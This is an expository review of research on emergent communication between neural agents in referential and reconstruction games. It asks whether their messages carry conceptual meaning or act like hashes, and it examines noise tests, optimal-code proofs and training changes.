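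The sender and receiver must have received the same two noise lists, since a message about one random list can't help anyone choose between two unrelated ones. The noise results are therefore best compared with the results on the same images, where both agents also had identical inputs. When noise replaced photographs, scores fell by 5 points for the agents trained on the same images and by 11 points for those trained on different images. The larger drop may mean that the second pair depended more on the content of photographs, or that their code worked less well on unfamiliar input.

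Noise is also easy in one respect, because the agents never had to tell apart two nearly identical lists. Two random lists of this length are almost always nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine between −0.03 and 0.03, which makes them about as dissimilar as the cabin and the telephone were in VGG.

Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents can communicate about inputs that have no conceptual content, and the results clearly support this. They also suggest that the agents "haven't extracted any concept-level information" during training. This is a much stronger claim, and their own table gives reason to doubt it.

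### Swapping the target

Bouchacourt and Baroni also tested how the sender chose its symbols. They generated 1,000 pairs of noise lists and showed each pair to the sender twice, with a different list as the target each time. In both versions of the game, the sender's most probable symbol changed for more than 99% of the pairs. They took this as a sign that the sender compares the two inputs instead of describing the target by itself.

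A symbol that changes for more than 99% of pairs suggests that the sender took the other list into account. A sender that named only the target would also usually change its symbol after a swap, just as a person would say "beaver" for one target and "bayonet" for the other, but it would sometimes give both lists the same name. If it uses symbol *i* for a share *p*ᵢ of all noise lists, two independent lists get the same symbol with probability Σ*p*ᵢ². With 100 symbols, this probability is at least 1%, and exactly 1% only if the sender uses all the symbols equally often, so the symbol could change for at most 99% of pairs. If the sender used only 38 symbols, as in the original experiment, the limit would be 97.4%.

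Small vocabularies provide clearer evidence. Lazaridou and colleagues also tested a more general sender that used only two symbols, and the agents still succeeded 99% of the time with photographs. If each symbol described only the target, the same symbol would fit both photographs in about half of all rounds. The receiver would have to guess in those rounds, so the agents could succeed only about 75% of the time.

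*Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni, 2016), an earlier pilot study, shows how two symbols can be enough. The researchers inspected the weights of agents with a two-symbol vocabulary and found rules such as "send the first symbol if the third number in the embedding is higher for the target than for the other image, and otherwise send the second." This rule works for nearly any two lists of numbers, including random ones, because their third numbers will almost never be equal.

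Bouchacourt and Baroni's sender can learn such rules easily because it always receives both images and combines their representations number by number. A sender that receives only the target, like the one in the pixel-based games, cannot compare it with the other image.

A relative message can still be conceptual. The pilot study gives the example of the Mona Lisa, who is "the smiling one" next to a frowning face but not next to a broad grin. People often use words such as "bigger" or "darker" this way. The swap check can therefore reveal something about the form of the code, but not whether the properties it compares are conceptual.

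### What success on noise can and cannot prove

Bouchacourt and Baroni generated the noise as embeddings, so VGG never processed it. Later accounts sometimes describe the noise as images. For example, Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, write that agents can succeed when the images are random noise. Bouchacourt and Baroni themselves speak of "pseudo-images" and print a pair of noise lists as grey squares. Because the agents received arbitrary lists of numbers, the experiment does not show how they would respond to photographs of television static, which VGG might turn into embeddings that are all very similar.

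This matters because the numbers in a real embedding carry information about the photograph. Suppose the third number is high for furry animals and low for everything else. An agent that compares the third numbers of photographs is in effect saying "the furrier one", which describes what the images depict. With noise, the same rule still picks out the target, but the third number no longer has anything to do with fur. The agents could therefore pass the noise test with a code that is at least partly conceptual when they use it on photographs.

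Similarly, people who have to describe abstract tangram shapes to each other soon agree on names for them. Two people understanding each other when they call a shape "the rabbit" doesn't show that "rabbit" lacks conceptual meaning when they talk about animals.

The scores on different images are direct evidence that the messages carried some information about categories. The sender and receiver had different photographs, matched only by concept, so they could beat 50% only if the messages conveyed something that photographs of the same concept tend to share. The agents trained on different images scored 83%, which is what they would get if the receiver knew the answer in 66% of rounds and guessed in the rest. The agents trained on the same images scored 72%, although their training had not required them to communicate about categories.

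However, information about a category is not always conceptual. Most avocados are green and most photographs of dolphins contain a lot of blue, so a message about colour would often help even when the sender and receiver see different photographs. In one of the pixel-based games by Lazaridou and colleagues, the object appeared in a different place for the sender than for the receiver, and the agents developed a code that mainly described its colour. The different views stopped them from relying on location, but they could still use any other property the views shared.

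These cases also show that "spurious" is not always the right word for the features the agents use. *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (2021) describes agents as communicating through spurious features when they exploit obscure patterns in single inputs. But in the same-image game, the correct answer is the target photograph itself, so any difference between the two photographs is a legitimate way to identify it. A code for brightness would be low-level but not spurious. In the different-image game, the concept determines the correct answer, so a green background would be spurious if it merely happened to be common in photographs of avocados.

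Failure on noise would not prove that a code is conceptual either. Agents that see pixels and communicate only about which image is brighter on average would have an entirely low-level code, but they would probably fail on images whose 150,528 colour values are all random. If each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 255, the average brightness of such an image typically varies by only about 0.2 on that scale. The two images would look equally bright, so the agents would have almost nothing to communicate. Agents could also fail because noise is so unlike their training data that it disrupts whatever code they have, conceptual or not.

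This limits what the noise test can show about whether a change in training has made messages more conceptual, which is how some later studies use it. A lower score on noise may mean that agents now depend on image content, or only that they have switched to a low-level feature that noise lacks. To tell these apart, researchers also need to test agents on real images in which the concept stays the same while colour, brightness and background change.

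## Why a communication game can be won without concepts

The noise test examines agents after training, but we can also work out mathematically which codes the game rewards. Two agents can win nearly every round using labels unrelated to what the images depict, as long as both compute the labels the same way.

### Winning with arbitrary labels

A *hash* is a short label that a fixed rule computes from a longer piece of data. For a photograph, the rule might be to add up all 150,528 colour values and keep the last two digits of the total, which gives 100 possible labels. Two photographs of the same cow taken a second apart would get unrelated labels, and one of them might share its label with a photograph of a teapot. But if both agents know the rule, the sender can transmit the target's label, and the receiver can compute every candidate's label and pick the one that matches. The receiver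 can be wrong only if a distractor (a candidate other than the target) has the same label.

Suppose there are *n* candidates, and each distractor has the target's symbol with probability *p*, independently of the others. If *k* distractors share the symbol, the receiver must guess among *k* + 1 images and is right with probability 1/(*k* + 1). The average over all values of *k* is

accuracy = Σ C(*n* − 1, *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ / (*k* + 1),

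where C(*n* − 1, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* − 1 distractors. Since C(*n* − 1, *k*)/(*k* + 1) equals C(*n*, *k* + 1)/*n*, the sum simplifies to

accuracy = (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ) / (*np*).

The table applies this formula to three codes.

| Code | Candidates | *p* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random symbols | 2 | 1/100 | 99.5% |
| 2,048 random symbols | 128 | 1/2,048 | 97.0% |
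| Correct names for 1,000 equally common categories | 128 | 1/1,000 | 93.9% |

The random code with 2,048 symbols beats the perfect naming code because it has more symbols. With 1,000 symbols, it would score the same 93.9% as the naming code. Whether the symbols mean anything doesn't affect the score, because the formula contains only *n* and *p*. In practice, meaningful symbols can even lower the score, because some kinds of object are much more common than others, and the receiver has to guess more often when a name fits many images.

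Mihai and Hare (2019), in *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games*, call hash codes "an optimal (if very unhuman) way to play". Their agents had to pick one CIFAR-10 image out of 128. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so agents that communicated only the class, without error, would have won 7.8% of rounds. The agents won 88% of rounds with an image encoder pretrained on ImageNet, and 95% with one that had random, untrained weights. High scores therefore require a lot of information besides the class. People would probably supply it by describing the object's colour and position, but a hash works just as well.

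### A definition of consistent meaning

*Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) works out which codes are optimal in two kinds of game. In the referential game, which the paper calls *discrimination*, the receiver has to tell the target from other candidates. In a *reconstruction* game, the receiver sees no candidates and must produce the target image from the message. The loss, which training tries to minimise, is the squared distance between the receiver's image and the target.

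Both games usually have fewer messages than images, so each message stands for a group of images. Ben Zion and colleagues reason that if a message means something, the images in its group should have something in common. They call a code *semantically consistent* if images that share a message vary less, on average, than images in general. If *X* is a random image and *S*(*X*) is the message the sender gives it, the condition is

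E[Var(*X* | *S*(*X*) = *m*)] < Var(*X*).

Here Var is the average squared distance of images from their mean, and E is the average over messages *m*, weighted by how often the sender uses each. Ben Zion and colleagues first state the idea in terms of pairs: two random images with the same message must be closer together, on average, than two random images overall. The two versions match exactly only if all messages are equally common, because random pairs that share a message come disproportionately from the most common messages.

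### Why reconstruction favours similar images

The proof for reconstruction starts by fixing the sender's code and finding the receiver's best reply. If a message stands for a group of images, the guess with the lowest expected squared distance is the group's mean. The expected loss is then the average variance within groups,

Σ *P*(*m*) · Var(*X* | *S*(*X*) = *m*),

where *P*(*m*) is the probability of message *m*. An optimal sender must make this as small as possible.

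*K-means clustering*, a standard method for sorting points into *k* groups, also minimises this quantity. It assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats both steps. In the reconstruction game, the sender assigns each target to a group by choosing the message whose reconstruction is closest to it, and the receiver moves the centres by updating its reconstructions.

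Total variance is the sum of the variance within groups and the variance between group means. Minimising the variance within groups therefore maximises the variance between their means. If the sender can produce a code whose group means differ, an optimal code must have group means that differ at least as much, so the optimal code is semantically consistent.

Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel (2009) had already found something similar in game theory. In the game studied in *Voronoi Languages*, the sender and receiver lose more the further the receiver's interpretation of a word is from what the sender observed. The best codes use every word and divide the space into convex regions, each containing the points nearest to one prototype. With two words for the numbers from 0 to 1, the words mean "below a half" and "above a half", and the receiver interprets them as 1/4 and 3/4.

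When similar images share a message, the receiver cannot tell them apart. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a related weakness in text explanations of a language model's internal states that had been trained by reconstruction. The explanations identified the right state's description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other states, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with versions that changed a single claim.

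### Why discrimination permits arbitrary groups

In the discrimination game, the receiver's best reply is to rule out every candidate with a different message and guess evenly among the rest, as in the hash calculation. Ben Zion and colleagues show that, with two candidates, an optimal sender only has to minimise

Σ *P*(*m*)²,

which is the probability that two random images share a message. With more candidates the formula is longer, but it still depends only on how often the sender uses each message. For a finite set of messages, any code that uses them all equally often is optimal, whichever images it groups together.

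One of their examples replaces images with the twelve numbers from −6 to 6, leaving out zero. The sender has six messages and gives each number the same message as its negative, so 3 and −3 share one. Another code could pair neighbours, such as 3 with 4. Both codes use each message for two numbers, and with either code the players win 91.7% of rounds with two candidates.

In the reconstruction game, the code that pairs opposites does much worse than the code that pairs neighbours. When 3 and −3 share a message, the receiver's best guess is 0, as it is for every other pair of opposites. The average squared error is therefore 15.2, the same as with no message. Pairing neighbours reduces it to 0.25. The code that pairs opposites is thus optimal for discrimination but not semantically consistent.

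The example also shows a weakness in the definition, because a code can have a clear meaning and still fail a test based on distance. A person could easily explain the code that pairs opposites, since each message gives the size of the number but not its sign. Similarly, a message meaning "cow" might cover photographs with very different pixels.

### Using labels to change the reward

Using class labels to choose the candidates is one way to make discrimination reward concepts. Ben Zion and colleagues analyse a version where the distractors always belong to different classes from the target. With two candidates and equally common classes, an optimal sender minimises the probability that two random images share a message but not a class, which favours using each message for only one class. One message per class is enough for perfect accuracy, and a sender with several messages for cows can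 still divide the cows among them arbitrarily.

In another version, a different image of the same class replaces the target among the candidates, and the receiver must pick that image. The best code then maximises the *mutual information* between messages and labels, which means that messages reduce uncertainty about the class as much as possible. A hash of the target's pixels is useless because the receiver never sees those pixels.

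Neither version guarantees that the sender recognises the object, because a message triggered by grass can still help predict the label "cow". The agents also get no reward for finding categories of their own, so the concepts come from the people who labelled the images.

Choosing distractors from the target's own class has the opposite effect. Knowing the class no longer helps the receiver find the target, so the best codes assign different messages to images of the same class. Ben Zion and colleagues expect such codes to be counter-intuitive.

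In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) trained agents on everyday photographs with nine distractors, then trained a system to translate the agents' messages into English without any paired examples. They scored the translations with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with human captions.

| Distractors | Game accuracy | BLEU |
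|---|---|---|
| Same category as target | 70.5% | 7.4 |
| Same broad category, such as animals | 77.4% | 6.1 |
| Random | 80.2% | 6.9 |
| Other categories | 78.4% | 9.2 |

Codes from the game with distractors from other categories were the easiest to translate, which fits the theory. But codes from the same-category game were no harder to translate than those from the random game. The test is imperfect because many of the photographs show several kinds of object, and the agents started with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet labels. All the scores are low. Levy and colleagues judge that the translations usually capture the main objects or themes but miss details.

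### Experiments on shapes and digits

Ben Zion and colleagues tested their theory on two sets of simple images, Shapes, which has one coloured shape per image, and MNIST, which has one handwritten digit per image. Each message had four symbols from a vocabulary of ten, so 10,000 messages were possible. The discrimination agents had to choose among 41 images. To score the reconstruction agents on the same task, the researchers counted the candidate closest to the receiver's reconstruction as its choice.

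They also measured the variance within messages and compared it with a shuffled version of each code, which kept the number of images per message but reassigned the images at random. The comparison is needed because small groups vary less whatever they contain. Assigning 896 images (the size of the Shapes test set) at random to 300 messages lowers the variance by about a third on average, so such a code would technically count as semantically consistent.

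| Images | Training | Accuracy among 41 | Messages used | Variance within messages | After shuffling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Reconstruction | 31.6% | 307 | 1,334 | 2,555 | 48% |
| Shapes | Discrimination | 62.0% | 252 | 2,280 | 2,794 | 18% |
| MNIST | Reconstruction | 88.0% | 2,524 | 372 | 1,030 | 64% |
| MNIST | Discrimination | 78.8% | 402 | 1,226 | 1,785 | 31% |
| MNIST | Discrimination, distractors from other classes | 87.1% | 287 | 1,382 | 1,822 | 24% |

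As the theory predicts, reconstruction produced more consistent codes than discrimination on both datasets. However, the discrimination agents' codes were also more consistent than their shuffled versions, although their reward didn't require consistency. The discrimination agents also used fewer messages than the reconstruction agents, whereas the theory predicts that they should use as many as possible. On MNIST, the reconstruction agents even did better at the discrimination task than the discrimination agents.

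The researchers also calculated the purity of the MNIST messages, using the ten digits as categories. Purity was nearly perfect for agents trained on reconstruction and much lower for those trained on ordinary discrimination. The reconstruction result is less impressive than it looks, because those agents used 2,524 messages for 5,440 images, about two images per message, and a message used only once is automatically 100% pure. Compared with shuffled codes, purity improved most for the agents whose distractors came from other classes, even though these agents had the smallest reduction in variance of the three, meaning their messages improved least at grouping similar images.

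### When distance measures brightness

The definition treats images as similar in meaning if they are close together, but two images can be close only because they are equally bright. For example, a set might contain four images: a dark cow, a dark car, a bright cow and a bright car. If changing the brightness moves an image three units and changing the object moves it one unit at right angles to that, the images form the corners of a rectangle and their total variance is 2.5. A sender with two messages could divide the images evenly in three ways.

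| Images that share a message | Variance within messages | Consistent? | Accuracy with two candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same brightness | 0.25 | Yes | 75% |
| Same object | 2.25 | Yes | 75% |
| Neither in common | 2.5 | No | 75% |

The discrimination game rewards all three codes equally. Reconstruction rules out the arbitrary code, but it rewards the brightness code more than the object code because brightness accounts for more of the distance. A code that sorts images by average brightness always counts as consistent if its messages differ in average brightness, because it then explains at least some of the variance. So semantic consistency can show that a code isn't arbitrary, but not that it's conceptual.

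Ben Zion and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on distance reflecting meaning, and suggest that embeddings may be better for this than raw pixels. Their experiments measured distance between embeddings from an encoder trained to reproduce images. Such an encoder is likely to retain brightness, because reproducing an image requires it. The agents received the images through the same frozen encoder, so the experiments measured similarity between the same embeddings that the agents were given.

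Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested whether the patterns that account for most of the pixel variation between images are also the most useful for classifying them. A network trained on the dominant patterns in small ImageNet photographs, with 90% of the variance, classified 45% of test images correctly. Another, trained on an overlapping set of the weakest patterns, with only 20% of the variance, got 55% right. Training a model to reconstruct images rewards it for capturing the dominant patterns first, although they were less useful for recognising objects.

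The mismatch was much smaller for images without backgrounds. Shapes and MNIST have no varied scenery behind the objects, so they favour reconstruction. The results may not carry over to photographs, where a large area of sky or grass can affect the distance more than the animal does.

### Similar messages for similar images

Semantic consistency doesn't depend on how different messages relate to each other. A semantically consistent code could still use nearly identical strings of symbols for a square and a circle, and very different strings for two squares. Ben Zion and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, *spatial meaningfulness*, which also requires images with similar messages to be closer together, on average, than random images.

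They prove that reconstruction leads to this property if the receiver meets two conditions. Its output must not change too quickly as the message changes, and its loss on every image must be at most a quarter of the average loss from always giving the same best guess. The second condition is demanding because a single badly reconstructed image breaks it. For discrimination, they give a receiver that meets both conditions but whose best sender pairs opposite numbers, as in the earlier example.

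The experiments did not settle whether trained agents behave this way. The researchers restricted messages to five clusters of similar strings, then measured the variance within each cluster. Compared with a random code, reconstruction lowered the variance more than discrimination on Shapes (4.4% against 2.9%), but less on MNIST (6.8% against 9.2%). The researchers suggest that clusters of 16 messages may have been too large.

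### From optimal codes to trained networks

The main proofs assume that the receiver can compute any function, including one that lists the correct message for every possible image. They also describe only the best possible codes. For discrimination, they show that some of these codes are arbitrary, but not that training tends to find the arbitrary ones.

The trained discrimination agents were far from optimal. If the Shapes agents had used their 252 messages equally often and shared the code perfectly, they would have won about 92% of rounds instead of 62%. With all 10,000 messages, they would have won 99.8%. A network cannot easily learn an arbitrary list and apply it to new images, and it tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. This may be why the discrimination codes were partly consistent anyway.

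*Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019) offers a possible reason for the small number of messages. It reports that agents who succeed at a task tend towards the simplest code that solves it. But the Shapes agents still lost 38% of rounds, so extra messages could still have helped them. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) also found only a loose relation between accuracy and entropy (how varied and unpredictable the messages are), with a correlation of 0.57, and no strict tendency to minimise entropy.

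Other work confirms that the loss alone does not determine what a network learns. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studied a task closely related to discrimination, in which training brings the representations of altered copies of an image together and pushes those of different images apart. Networks with the same loss differed greatly in how useful their representations were for classification, depending on their design and the training algorithm. Balestriero and LeCun found the same problem with reconstruction. They trained pairs of networks that reconstructed images equally well, yet accuracy on ten ImageNet classes ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

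Small changes to a game can also change the code agents use to communicate, with little effect on their success. In two of the pixel-based games by Lazaridou and colleagues, agents scored 93.7% and 93.2%, although their messages differed greatly in form and meaning.

Ben Zion and colleagues present their theory as support for Bouchacourt and Baroni's finding that agents can communicate about noise, but the theory is compatible with that finding and does not predict it. A code memorised image by image would be arbitrary and still fail on noise, whereas a hash that works on any list of numbers could succeed. *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023) reports that agents with pretrained encoders, trained to discriminate between ImageNet photographs, performed at chance on noise. Those agents had evidently not learned such a hash, even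 though it would have worked well in the game.

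## Training changes meant to make messages conceptual

The referential game rewards a hash as much as a description, but researchers can change the game or the agents so that hashes work less well. They can show the sender and receiver different versions of the target, start from encoders that already recognise objects, or penalise agents whose representations drift away from their input. Some agents trained in these ways can't communicate about noise, but others still can.

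### How close a code is to hashing

In Mihai and Hare's game, the receiver scores all 128 CIFAR-10 images against the message and picks the best match. The scores also rank the other images. If the message conveys "car", the other cars should rank near the top, so Mihai and Hare measured the average rank of all images from the target's class.

A set of 128 images contains, on average, 13.7 from the target's class, counting the target itself. With a perfect hash, the target ranks first and the others land anywhere, for an average rank of about 60. With a code that conveys the class and also singles out the target, these images fill the first places and their average rank is 7.35. (In 2019, Mihai and Hare put the two ends of the scale at 59.5 and 6.5 to 7.)

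Their first results came from one trained pair of agents per setting. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (Mihai and Hare, 2021) reports averages over seven runs per setting. The table compares agents whose encoder had learned from ImageNet labels with agents whose encoder learned only from playing the game.

| Change to the images | ImageNet encoder: accuracy | ImageNet encoder: average rank | Encoder learned in game: accuracy | Encoder learned in game: average rank |
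|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 46.3 | 94% | 57.1 |
| Noise added to sender's image | 89% | 46.4 | 94% | 57.3 |
| Sender's image rotated | 80% | 42.9 | 92% | 55.8 |
| Both images altered independently | 48% | 38.1 | 72% | 42.4 |

Agents that learned to see by playing the game came close to pure hashing. Adding noise to the sender's image made no difference, and rotating it by a random multiple of 90 degrees made little difference. Mihai and Hare suggest that a sender can learn to undo such changes. It can't do this when the receiver's image has also changed at random. Independently cropping and recolouring both images had a much larger effect.

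They also trained the sender to work out how far its image had been rotated. This usually requires recognising the object and knowing its normal orientation. When they combined this task with independent changes to both images, the average rank fell to 37.2, the best result in either study and a little over two-fifths of the way from hashing to full category coding. Accuracy was 53%. The target was among the receiver's top five choices 92% of the time, compared with about 36% if the message had conveyed only the class.

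The messages must therefore have contained a lot besides the class. Mihai and Hare acknowledge that the extra content could be a description of the object or just a hash that survives cropping and recolouring, and the scale can't show which. Messages about colour also score higher on the scale, because many ships and aeroplanes appear against blue. Some human descriptions may score lower, because someone who heard "yellow car" might rank a yellow lorry above a black car.

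### Showing each agent a different view

In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) used independent changes to each agent's pictures on a larger scale. They trained agents from random weights on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The sender saw only the target photograph and sent one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver tried to pick the target from 128 photographs. With augmentation, each agent saw its own randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred version of every picture.

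After training, the researchers tested the agents on unaltered and altered photographs, on photographs from 80 new classes, and on pictures made of random pixels. Guessing would be right 0.8% of the time. In some pairs the sender and receiver shared one visual network, and in others each had its own.

| Augmentation in training | Visual networks | Familiar classes | New classes | Noise | Familiar classes, altered |
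|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Separate | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% | 1.9% |
| No | Shared | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% | 0.9% |
| Yes | Separate | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% | 65.6% |
| Yes | Shared | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% | 64.4% |

The agents trained without augmentation scored higher on ordinary photographs, but the other columns suggest that they were using something close to a hash. They did equally well on familiar and new classes, and the best pair lost only eight points on noise. Both pairs did little better than chance on cropped and recoloured photographs, although a person would still recognise most of the objects.

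Augmentation works because the sender and receiver have to arrive at matching answers from different pixels. A choice among 2,048 symbols carries as much information as 11 yes-or-no answers. If each answer is the same for both views 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 11 match in 90% of rounds. If that 99% drops to 90%, all 11 match in only 31% of rounds. With a hash of exact pixel values, each answer would match only half the time, so all 11 would match in one round out of 2,048. Real receivers can tolerate partial matches, but training still favours properties that survive the augmentation.

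Those properties need not be conceptual. Cropping, recolouring and blurring leave most of the background in place, so agents can still use it. A rough layout of light and dark areas may survive too. Agents that relied on that layout would also score at chance on pictures of random pixels, which don't have one.

### Do the symbols match categories?

Dessì and colleagues warn that chance performance on noise is "not sufficient" to show that symbols stand for things people would recognise, so they compared the symbols with ImageNet's labels in two ways.

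*Normalised mutual information* (nMI) measures how much the symbol *S* and the label *L* reveal about each other:

nMI = I(*L*; *S*) / ((H(*L*) + H(*S*)) / 2).

Here I is the mutual information and H is the entropy. The score runs from 0 to 1. The second measure, *WNsim*, takes all pairs of photographs that share a symbol and averages how close their classes are in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. A symbol that covers cats and dogs lowers this score less than one that covers cats and skyscrapers.

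| Agents or method | nMI | WNsim |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation, separate networks | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| No augmentation, shared network | Not distinguishable from chance | Not distinguishable from chance |
| Augmentation, separate networks | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Augmentation, shared network | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Clusters of SimCLR embeddings | 0.59 | 0.18 |

The nMI scores are less impressive than they look, because even random symbols would score about 0.5. The test set has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, so each of 2,048 equally common symbols would cover only about 24 photographs and would leave out most classes even if the symbols were random. The score of 0.50 is therefore barely better than chance, although Dessì and colleagues found the difference statistically significant. The rise to 0.58 is real but modest.

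The last row is a comparison with SimCLR, which trains an encoder without labels by making the embeddings of two altered copies of a picture similar. Dessì and colleagues took their augmentation from SimCLR. Their agents' symbols matched the labels about as well as the clusters that a standard algorithm found in SimCLR's embeddings.

The groups are partly based on setting. When the researchers looked at photographs that shared a symbol, they found birds on branches, dogs indoors, things that glow in the dark, and living things in grass. People can understand these groups, and the background is a legitimate way to identify a particular photograph. But a symbol for "living things in grass" would be a poor way to tell someone about a cow on the beach.

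Augmentation also improved the features the agents' visual networks learned. Dessì and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the sender's features. It named the right ImageNet class 59% to 60% of the time when the agents had been trained with augmentation, and less than 5% of the time when they hadn't. So an agent can win 9 games out of 10 with features that are little help in recognising objects.

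### Starting from encoders that recognise objects

In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues used seven pretrained encoders and kept them frozen. Five had learned from ImageNet labels, one from the COCO collection of everyday scenes, and one, DINO, from images without labels. The sender had a single trainable layer, which turned the encoder's output into a message of 16 or 64 continuous numbers. The receiver had two trainable layers and chose from 64 photographs.

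With the longer messages, pairs with the same encoder won 98.6% of rounds and pairs with different encoders won 99.2%. Without augmentation in training, every pair scored at chance on noise. When Mahaut and colleagues added augmentation, accuracy for pairs with the same encoder fell to 90.2% on familiar classes and from 94.8% to 61.2% on new ones. They suggest that pretrained encoders already ignore low-level detail, so the altered images made the game harder without teaching the agents anything.

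The choice of encoders probably matters here. Five of the seven had learned to name the object in a photograph, and Mahaut and colleagues used the output from the end of each network, where the features are probably most closely tied to that task. The agents' messages therefore very likely have something to do with categories.

Other tests also suggest that the messages concerned more than pixels. Blurring all the pictures, which makes objects hard for people to recognise too, lowered accuracy much more than turning them grey, shifting their colours or resizing them. The messages also contained more than the class. When all 32 candidates came from one class, such as magpies, pairs with 64-number messages still won nearly half the rounds, compared with 3% for guessing.

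To see what the messages conveyed, the researchers trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites each message as a combination of a few components from a set of 1,024. The ImageNet pictures closest to one component showed black dogs of several breeds on white backgrounds, and one was a drawing. Among photographs of places, the closest matches to the same component included killer whales and people in black clothes, mostly against something white. The component may therefore stand partly for a dark thing on a light background, which is much closer to a low-level feature than "black dog" is.

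### Penalising drift

Kouwenhoven and colleagues re-examined the drift that Bouchacourt and Baroni had found. Their agents received DINOv2 embeddings, passed them through a trainable layer, and sent messages of up to two symbols from a vocabulary of 40. The embeddings came from 1,200 COCO photographs, 80% of which were used for training. Each round used a pair of photographs from the same category.

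The agents learned to tell the photographs apart, but as before, RSA agreement between sender and receiver rose during training while each agent's agreement with DINOv2 fell. The same happened in 42 combinations of vocabulary size and message length, and with embeddings from CLIP and from a ResNet. The drift was greatest with CLIP.

To prevent this, Kouwenhoven and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

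penalty = (1 − RSA_sr) + (1 − RSA_si) + (1 − RSA_ri).

The letters stand for the sender (s), the receiver (r) and the input embeddings (i). If the sender and receiver agree at 0.9, but each agrees with the input at only 0.4, the penalty is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.3. The first term alone would be only 0.1, because it doesn't measure whether both agents have drifted away from the input. Ordinary RSA depends on ranks, which change in jumps, so the researchers trained with a smooth approximation.

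The penalty worked as intended. All three RSA scores rose and stayed high, and the agents were as successful as before on COCO photographs.

It also raised *topographic similarity*, a common measure of whether a code has structure. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, traces the measure to Brighton and Kirby and says it is based on the idea that similar things should have similar messages. The score is the rank correlation between how far apart each pair of inputs is and how far apart their messages are. Suppose a red square, a red circle and a blue circle have the messages "ab", "ac" and "dc". The messages for any two of these shapes differ in as many symbols as the shapes differ in properties, so the score is 1. If the two circles swap messages, the score falls to −0.5.

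Many researchers treat high topographic similarity as a sign that agents combine symbols in a language-like way. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that, without the penalty, it also had a correlation of 0.84 with the agreement between the sender's and receiver's representations. With the penalty the correlation was 0.41, but agreement varied so little between runs that this figure is hard to interpret. They suggest that structured messages make it easier for the receiver to align its representations with the sender's. If so, a change in training that raises topographic similarity may only have brought the agents' representations closer together.

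Winoground is a set of paired pictures that differ in how the same things relate to each other. Agents with structured messages and undistorted input did no better on it, although they should have if they had developed something like a language. With or without the penalty, their accuracy on these pairs was above chance but lower than on COCO. They also still scored above chance on pairs of random noise.

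Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the agents were still not communicating as people do. The design of the game may be partly responsible, because both photographs in a training round came from the same category. According to Ben Zion and colleagues' analysis, this gives agents no reason to name the category. The penalty could have had a better chance of helping if the candidates had come from different categories.

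### A faithful copy of what?

The penalty ties agents' representations to an embedding, so it can make them only as conceptual as that embedding. If an encoder measured only brightness and contrast, agents' representations could match its embedding perfectly without encoding anything about objects. Real encoders are far better, but they also keep information that doesn't belong in a message, such as the traces of JPEG compression that Ramos and colleagues found. Penalizing drift from such an embedding does not train agents to discard these traces while keeping information about objects.

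Since RSA favours features that vary a lot, an agent could also keep a high score while losing a small but important difference, such as which of two people is holding the umbrella. The penalty applies to the agents' image representations, not to their messages, so a sender might represent everything DINOv2 does and still use its two symbols for colour.

Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Influence between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, directly tested how an encoder affects messages. They trained encoders to treat objects of the same colour, size or shape as especially similar, then had agents with these encoders play a communication game. These biases influenced what the agents communicated about.

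Their game also controls the background better than augmentation does. It used computer-generated scenes with 64 kinds of object, such as a tiny red cube. The sender and receiver could see the same kind of object from different angles, in rooms with different wall and floor colours, so a message about the wall did not help. *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents* (2026) describes a similar control, in which the agents may see different pictures with the same number of dots. However, someone has to decide in advance which properties count, as with class labels, and the background of a real photograph is much harder to vary than that of a generated scene.

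### Why the noise results differ

Two of these groups found agents at chance on noise, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues did not. Their tests differed in several ways.

| | Dessì and colleagues, with augmentation | Mahaut and colleagues | Kouwenhoven and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Trained in the game | Pretrained, frozen | Pretrained, frozen |
| Message | One of 2,048 symbols | 16 or 64 continuous numbers | Up to two of 40 symbols |
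| Candidates | 128 | 64 | 2 |
| Other candidates in training | Random | Random | Same category as target |
| Result on noise | Chance (0.8%) | Chance (1.6%) | Above chance (50%) |

A weak signal looks smaller when the receiver chooses among more candidates. Suppose the receiver's scores follow bell curves, and the target outscores any one distractor 60% of the time. The receiver would win 60% of rounds with two candidates but only about 1.9% with 128. Dessì and colleagues used 49,152 noise pictures, enough to distinguish 1.9% from the 0.8% expected by chance, so the number of candidates can't be the whole explanation.

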